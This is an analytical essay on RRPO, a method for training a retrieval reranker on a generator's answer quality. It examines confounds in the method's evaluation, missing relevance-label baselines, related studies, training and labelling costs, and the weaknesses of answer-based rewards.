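Training a reranker on a generator's answers usually changes more than the objective. In RRPO, Wu and colleagues trained the gte reranker on the full HotpotQA training set and tested it on other HotpotQA questions. The reranker could therefore adapt to the phrasing of these questions and to BM25's mistakes on them. The original gte had no such training, unless its earlier training data included HotpotQA, which the paper does not specify. Some or all of the gain could come from training on the test domain, and relevance labels for the same questions might have produced it too.

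### What a fair test would hold fixed

Let $M_0$ be the answer score with the original reranker, $M_{\text{rel}}$ the score after training on relevance labels for the target dataset's questions, and $M_{\text{ans}}$ the score after training on the generator's answers to those questions. The whole gain is then

$$M_{\text{ans}}-M_0=(M_{\text{rel}}-M_0)+(M_{\text{ans}}-M_{\text{rel}})$$

The difference $M_{\text{rel}}-M_0$ is the effect of training on the domain, and $M_{\text{ans}}-M_{\text{rel}}$ is the effect of the new objective. To measure the effect of the objective, a researcher would train two copies of the same reranker, changing only the labels. The questions, candidate pools, loss and passage budget should all match, since a different loss or passage budget can change the result by itself.

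Wu and colleagues report $M_{\text{ans}}$ and $M_0$ but not $M_{\text{rel}}$, so their gain of 2 F1 points on HotpotQA could be any mixture of the two effects. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which they present as tests beyond the training domain, the gains were at most 1.1 points. The practice explanation predicts a smaller gain away from the training questions, but the questions in these two datasets are also harder, which could have the same effect.

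### The missing baseline

Wu and colleagues did not train a supervised baseline. They explain in an appendix that HotpotQA and AmbigNQ supply answers but no relevance labels for the 100 retrieved candidates, and that training on MS MARCO instead would introduce a domain shift and make the comparison unfair.

The lack of labels is a smaller obstacle than this suggests, because HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. Wu and colleagues use a different copy of Wikipedia, cut into 100-word passages, so someone would have to match the sentences to the passages. A program could do most of this by looking in the same article for a passage that shares most of a sentence's words. It would miss some sentences that editors later rewrote or that are split across two passages.

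Other researchers have used such annotations. Yan and colleagues take most of their labels from dataset annotations and test rerankers on HotpotQA. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* scores selections from the top 100 candidates against gold evidence for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, from which AmbigNQ derives. Both studies search collections that fit the annotations, which makes it easier to match passages to them.

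An even simpler baseline would count a candidate as relevant if it contains the reference answer. RRPO already needs that answer to compute its reward, so these labels would require no extra annotation. They would be useless for yes-or-no questions, and some passages mention an answer without supporting it. But they don't depend on a generator, so training on them would show how much a reranker gains from additional training alone.

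The objection about domain shift also applies to the baseline that Wu and colleagues did use. If a reranker trained on MS MARCO is an unfair baseline on HotpotQA, so is the original gte, unless it had already been trained on similar questions.

### How much can domain practice matter?

In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO to rerank the titles and abstracts of scientific papers about COVID-19. The first stage combined BM25 with a dense retriever. Reranking lowered precision at 5, the share of relevant texts among the top five, from 0.600 to 0.404 in a collection of 1,000 papers and from 0.600 to 0.368 in a collection of 5,000. The researchers attribute the drop to the difference between web search and scientific text.

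However, they had no independent relevance labels and instead counted the first stage's own top three results as relevant. Its precision at 5 therefore had to be 3/5, or 0.600, the highest possible score. A reranker that replaced one of those three texts with a better one would have scored lower. The experiment therefore shows that the reranker ordered the results differently from the first stage, but not that it ranked scientific text badly. The paper also reports using 15 queries, but its precision of 0.620 for the top result alone is impossible with 15 queries and would fit 31 out of 50.

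*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a study of search in specialist Greek texts, gives better evidence. On 750 queries, an off-the-shelf cross-encoder lowered the ranking score by 0.006, a change indistinguishable from zero. After relevance training on Greek data, the same architecture raised the score by 0.047. On a larger set of 2,580 queries, the adapted model scored 0.029 higher than the original, with a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.037. The researchers then withdrew their initial conclusion that an unadapted reranker contributes nothing.

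Training on relevance labels can therefore produce clearly better rankings without a change of objective. Strich and colleagues recommend a reranker only if it has been trained on the target dataset. The effect is probably smaller for RRPO, because HotpotQA's English Wikipedia passages are closer to a general reranker's training data than specialist Greek text is. The Greek study also measured the quality of rankings rather than answers.

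### Four experiments that come close

At least four experiments change the labels and keep most other things fixed. None trains one reranker on human relevance labels and another on the measured quality of a generator's answers, using the same candidates for both.

Chang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment*, have the tightest controls. Their questions are about pictures, and the passages are short explanations that people wrote for the training questions. The generator, which can read images, receives only the reranker's top passage. For each training question, they pick one positive and one negative passage from the reranker's ten best candidates. They compare four ways of choosing the pair:

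- Answer correctness: the positive is the highest-ranked passage that leads to a right answer, and the negative is the highest-ranked one that leads to a wrong answer.
- Answer likelihood: the positive makes the right answer most probable, and the negative makes it least probable.
- Own order: the reranker's first choice is the positive and its last choice the negative.
- Random: chance decides.

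The table gives answer accuracy with the same contrastive loss throughout. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions and VQA-X has yes-or-no questions. Each result with training is an average over three runs.

| Labels | A-OKVQA, 4B generator (%) | A-OKVQA, 2B generator (%) | VQA-X, 4B generator (%) | VQA-X, 2B generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85.04 | 79.83 | 94.75 | 90.28 |
| Own order | 85.07 | 79.76 | 94.72 | 90.24 |
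| Random | 82.77 | 77.02 | 92.96 | 89.13 |
| Answer likelihood | 82.03 | 76.98 | 95.85 | 92.44 |
| Answer correctness | 87.00 | 84.67 | 96.27 | 94.82 |

Correctness labels gave the best results throughout, including with two other losses. Likelihood labels come from the same generator, but on A-OKVQA they did more harm than random labels. A signal from the generator is therefore not enough, and how a developer turns it into labels can matter more than whether to use it.

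Correctness labels tend to pair highly ranked passages, which are harder to tell apart and might train the reranker better. A version with only two candidates per question rules this out as the source of the gain, because every method must build its pair from the same two passages. With the 4B generator on A-OKVQA, correctness labels still reached 86.22%, against 81.45% for likelihood and 85.05% for the reranker's own order. However, the methods did not train on the same questions, because correctness labels skip any question for which all candidates lead to the same result.

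Own-order labels train the reranker on the domain but add no new information about it, so their failure does not show that relevance labels would fail. Chang and colleagues could easily have tested relevance labels, since their collection includes the explanation written for each training question, which is an obvious choice of relevant passage.

In the next table, the difference is the score with usefulness labels minus the score with the alternative.

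| Study | Model trained | Labels compared | Difference in answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | reranker | answer correctness, own order | +1.9 accuracy (A-OKVQA, 4B) | no relevance labels |
| *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector* | reranker | a teacher's usefulness selection, its relevance ranking | +1.0 to +3.2 exact match (HotpotQA), not significant (Natural Questions) | different numbers of passages |
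| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | retriever | a language model's top usefulness picks, human labels | +2.6 exact match (Natural Questions), −0.6 ROUGE-L (MS MARCO) | different annotators |
| Liu, Liang and colleagues | retriever | reward from answer F1, reward from nDCG | +0.06 F1 | one run each |

*Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector* compares passages that its 32-billion-parameter teacher ranked by relevance with passages the teacher selected for usefulness. On HotpotQA with a dense retriever, the top five passages of the relevance ranking included 80.9% of the gold passages, and Llama 3.1-8B's exact match was 40.1. The usefulness selection kept only about 2.2 passages per question and included slightly fewer of the gold passages, 78.6%, but exact match was 46.4. Since the relevance ranking supplied at least as much evidence, its extra passages are the most likely reason for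 the worse answers.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested their retrievers on relevance rankings for 14 datasets not used in training. The retriever trained on usefulness selections averaged an nDCG@10 of 45.3, compared with 43.1 for the one trained on human labels. If usefulness were very different from relevance, training on it should not improve relevance rankings, so this result favours the simpler explanation that the language model filled gaps in MS MARCO's labels.

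Only the two retriever studies compare a usefulness signal with real relevance labels using the same number of passages. In those studies, training on usefulness instead of relevance changed answer scores by −0.6 to 2.6 points. Liu, Liang and colleagues, whose comparison is closest to RRPO's kind of training, found almost no difference.

### What RRPO costs to train

HotpotQA has about 90,000 training questions. For each one, RRPO runs the generator three times on sampled passages and three times for the reference baseline. Two passes through the data would take about 1.08 million generator runs ($90{,}000\times6\times2$).

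Caching reduces this. The generator always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the reference reranker never changes, so the second pass can reuse all of the baseline answers:

| Generator runs | First pass | Second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For sampled passages | 270,000 | 270,000 | 540,000 |
| For the reference run | 270,000 | 0 | 270,000 |
| Total | 540,000 | 270,000 | 810,000 |

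This fits the nearly 50% saving that Wu and colleagues report for the later stages of training. The true total is somewhat lower because the reranker sometimes draws the same passages again.

At roughly 500 tokens per prompt, 810,000 runs process about 400 million tokens. Two rented GPUs with a combined speed of 10,000 tokens a second would take about 11 hours and cost around 20 dollars at 80 cents per GPU-hour. A commercial model priced at 2 dollars per million tokens would cost about 800 dollars. These estimates leave out training the reranker itself, which requires scoring 100 candidates per question.

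A reranker trained on answer quality is as small and fast as the same model trained on relevance labels. By comparison, the 1.7-billion-parameter selector in *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector* took 3.4 hours on eight GPUs to process HotpotQA's 7,405 test questions, or about 13 GPU-seconds per question.

### What labels cost instead

Zhang, Tang and colleagues estimate the cost of labelling 491,007 MS MARCO questions in three ways.

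| Labels | What the estimate includes | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Human relevance | 31 judgements per question at 9 cents each | 1,369,910 |
| Answer likelihood | one human answer per question at 9 cents, 448 dollars of computing | 44,639 |
| A language model's usefulness judgements | computing only | 339 |

The cost gap between human relevance labels and answer likelihood depends on how one counts the work. MS MARCO's editors marked passages while writing the answer, so the same work produced both the answer and the labels, without 31 separate judgements. At one payment of 9 cents per question, the human labels would cost about 44,200 dollars, slightly less than the likelihood labels, though 9 cents is a low price for writing an answer.

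HotpotQA's annotators also supplied supporting sentences along with the answers, so RRPO saves little human work on that dataset, although Wu and colleagues list avoiding expensive annotation among its benefits. It would save more work for a company that has thousands of resolved support requests with known answers but no record of which document contained each answer.

Language models have also made relevance labels cheaper. *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produce labels close to human quality. Rerankers trained with these extra labels consistently outperformed those trained without them.

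### What an answer score leaves out

A reward based on answers is only as good as the comparison with the reference. RRPO's sum of exact match, F1 and the hit term (whether the reference string appears in the answer) can give odd results:

| Generated answer | Reference | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Hit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sixteen | 16 | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 8, not 16 | 16 | no | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
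| 30-word explanation | another 30-word explanation, half the words the same | yes | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Short factual answers, which RRPO prompts for, mostly avoid these errors. But a correct long explanation almost never contains the reference word for word, so the hit term is −1 for nearly every long answer and no longer separates good passages from bad ones. Chang and colleagues avoid string matching on free text by using multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but a generator can guess those more easily.

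A correct answer also does not prove that the passages supported it. Some HotpotQA questions are yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess earns the full reward of 3 even if all the passages are irrelevant. Such guesses partly average out in training, but the reward does not measure whether a user could check the answer against the passages.

Wu and colleagues report only exact match and F1, so their results do not show whether RRPO makes answers better supported. Measuring support takes more than one score, because an answer can be faithful to poor evidence. Apurba and colleagues used RAGAS, a toolkit in which a language model rates a RAG system's output. As their collection grew from 1,000 to 15,000 papers, faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, rose from 0.917 to 0.960. Context recall, the share of the reference answer that the retrieved text supports,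 fell from 0.260 to 0.100. A reward could instead count a fact only if the answer cites a document that contains it, as Samuel and colleagues do when they measure coverage, but someone would have to list the facts for each training question and check the citations.

Many questions have no single reference answer. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* uses the query "how to treat depression" as an example. All the retrieved documents are relevant, but two repeat the same material on psychotherapy, one of those is from an unreliable source, and none covers self-regulation. A score for the final answer would not identify which of these faults the reranker should correct. If the scorer did not check sources, it might miss the unreliable one.

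Training on one kind of answer can also make a model worse at other searches. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested retrievers on 14 other datasets, the one trained on answer likelihood averaged an nDCG@10 of 38.4, compared with 43.1 for the one trained on human labels and 42.9 for plain BM25.

### Why keep relevance labels?

A relevance label depends only on the question and the passage, so it remains valid when a developer changes the generator, the prompt or the passage budget. RRPO's cached answers don't remain valid after such changes, so retraining for a new generator would mean repeating all 810,000 runs. Retraining may rarely be necessary, since RRPO's reranker also helped generators it had not been trained with, but a developer can only confirm this by testing the reranker with each new generator.

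Relevance labels also help to find the cause of a wrong answer, whereas an answer score is equally low whatever the cause. If a labelled passage was in the prompt, the generator probably failed to use it. If the passage was in the candidate pool but not in the prompt, the reranker left it out. If it was not in the pool, the retriever missed it.

Stored labels become less reliable as retrievers improve. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines how often generators decline to answer in multi-turn conversations. With two of the retrievers, some generators appeared to decline less often after searches classed as failures under the stored labels than when they had the labelled passage. Many of those searches had probably found a good passage that nobody had labelled. When the researchers replaced the stored labels with a language model's judgements of whether the text was sufficient,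 75 of 258 comparisons changed in sign or statistical significance, including 13 that changed sign.

Replacing one language-model judge with another changed only 25 of the comparisons, and none changed sign. A developer could therefore keep the human labels and have a model judge the unlabelled passages that a new retriever returns. Two models can make the same errors, though, so a person should still check a sample of the new labels.
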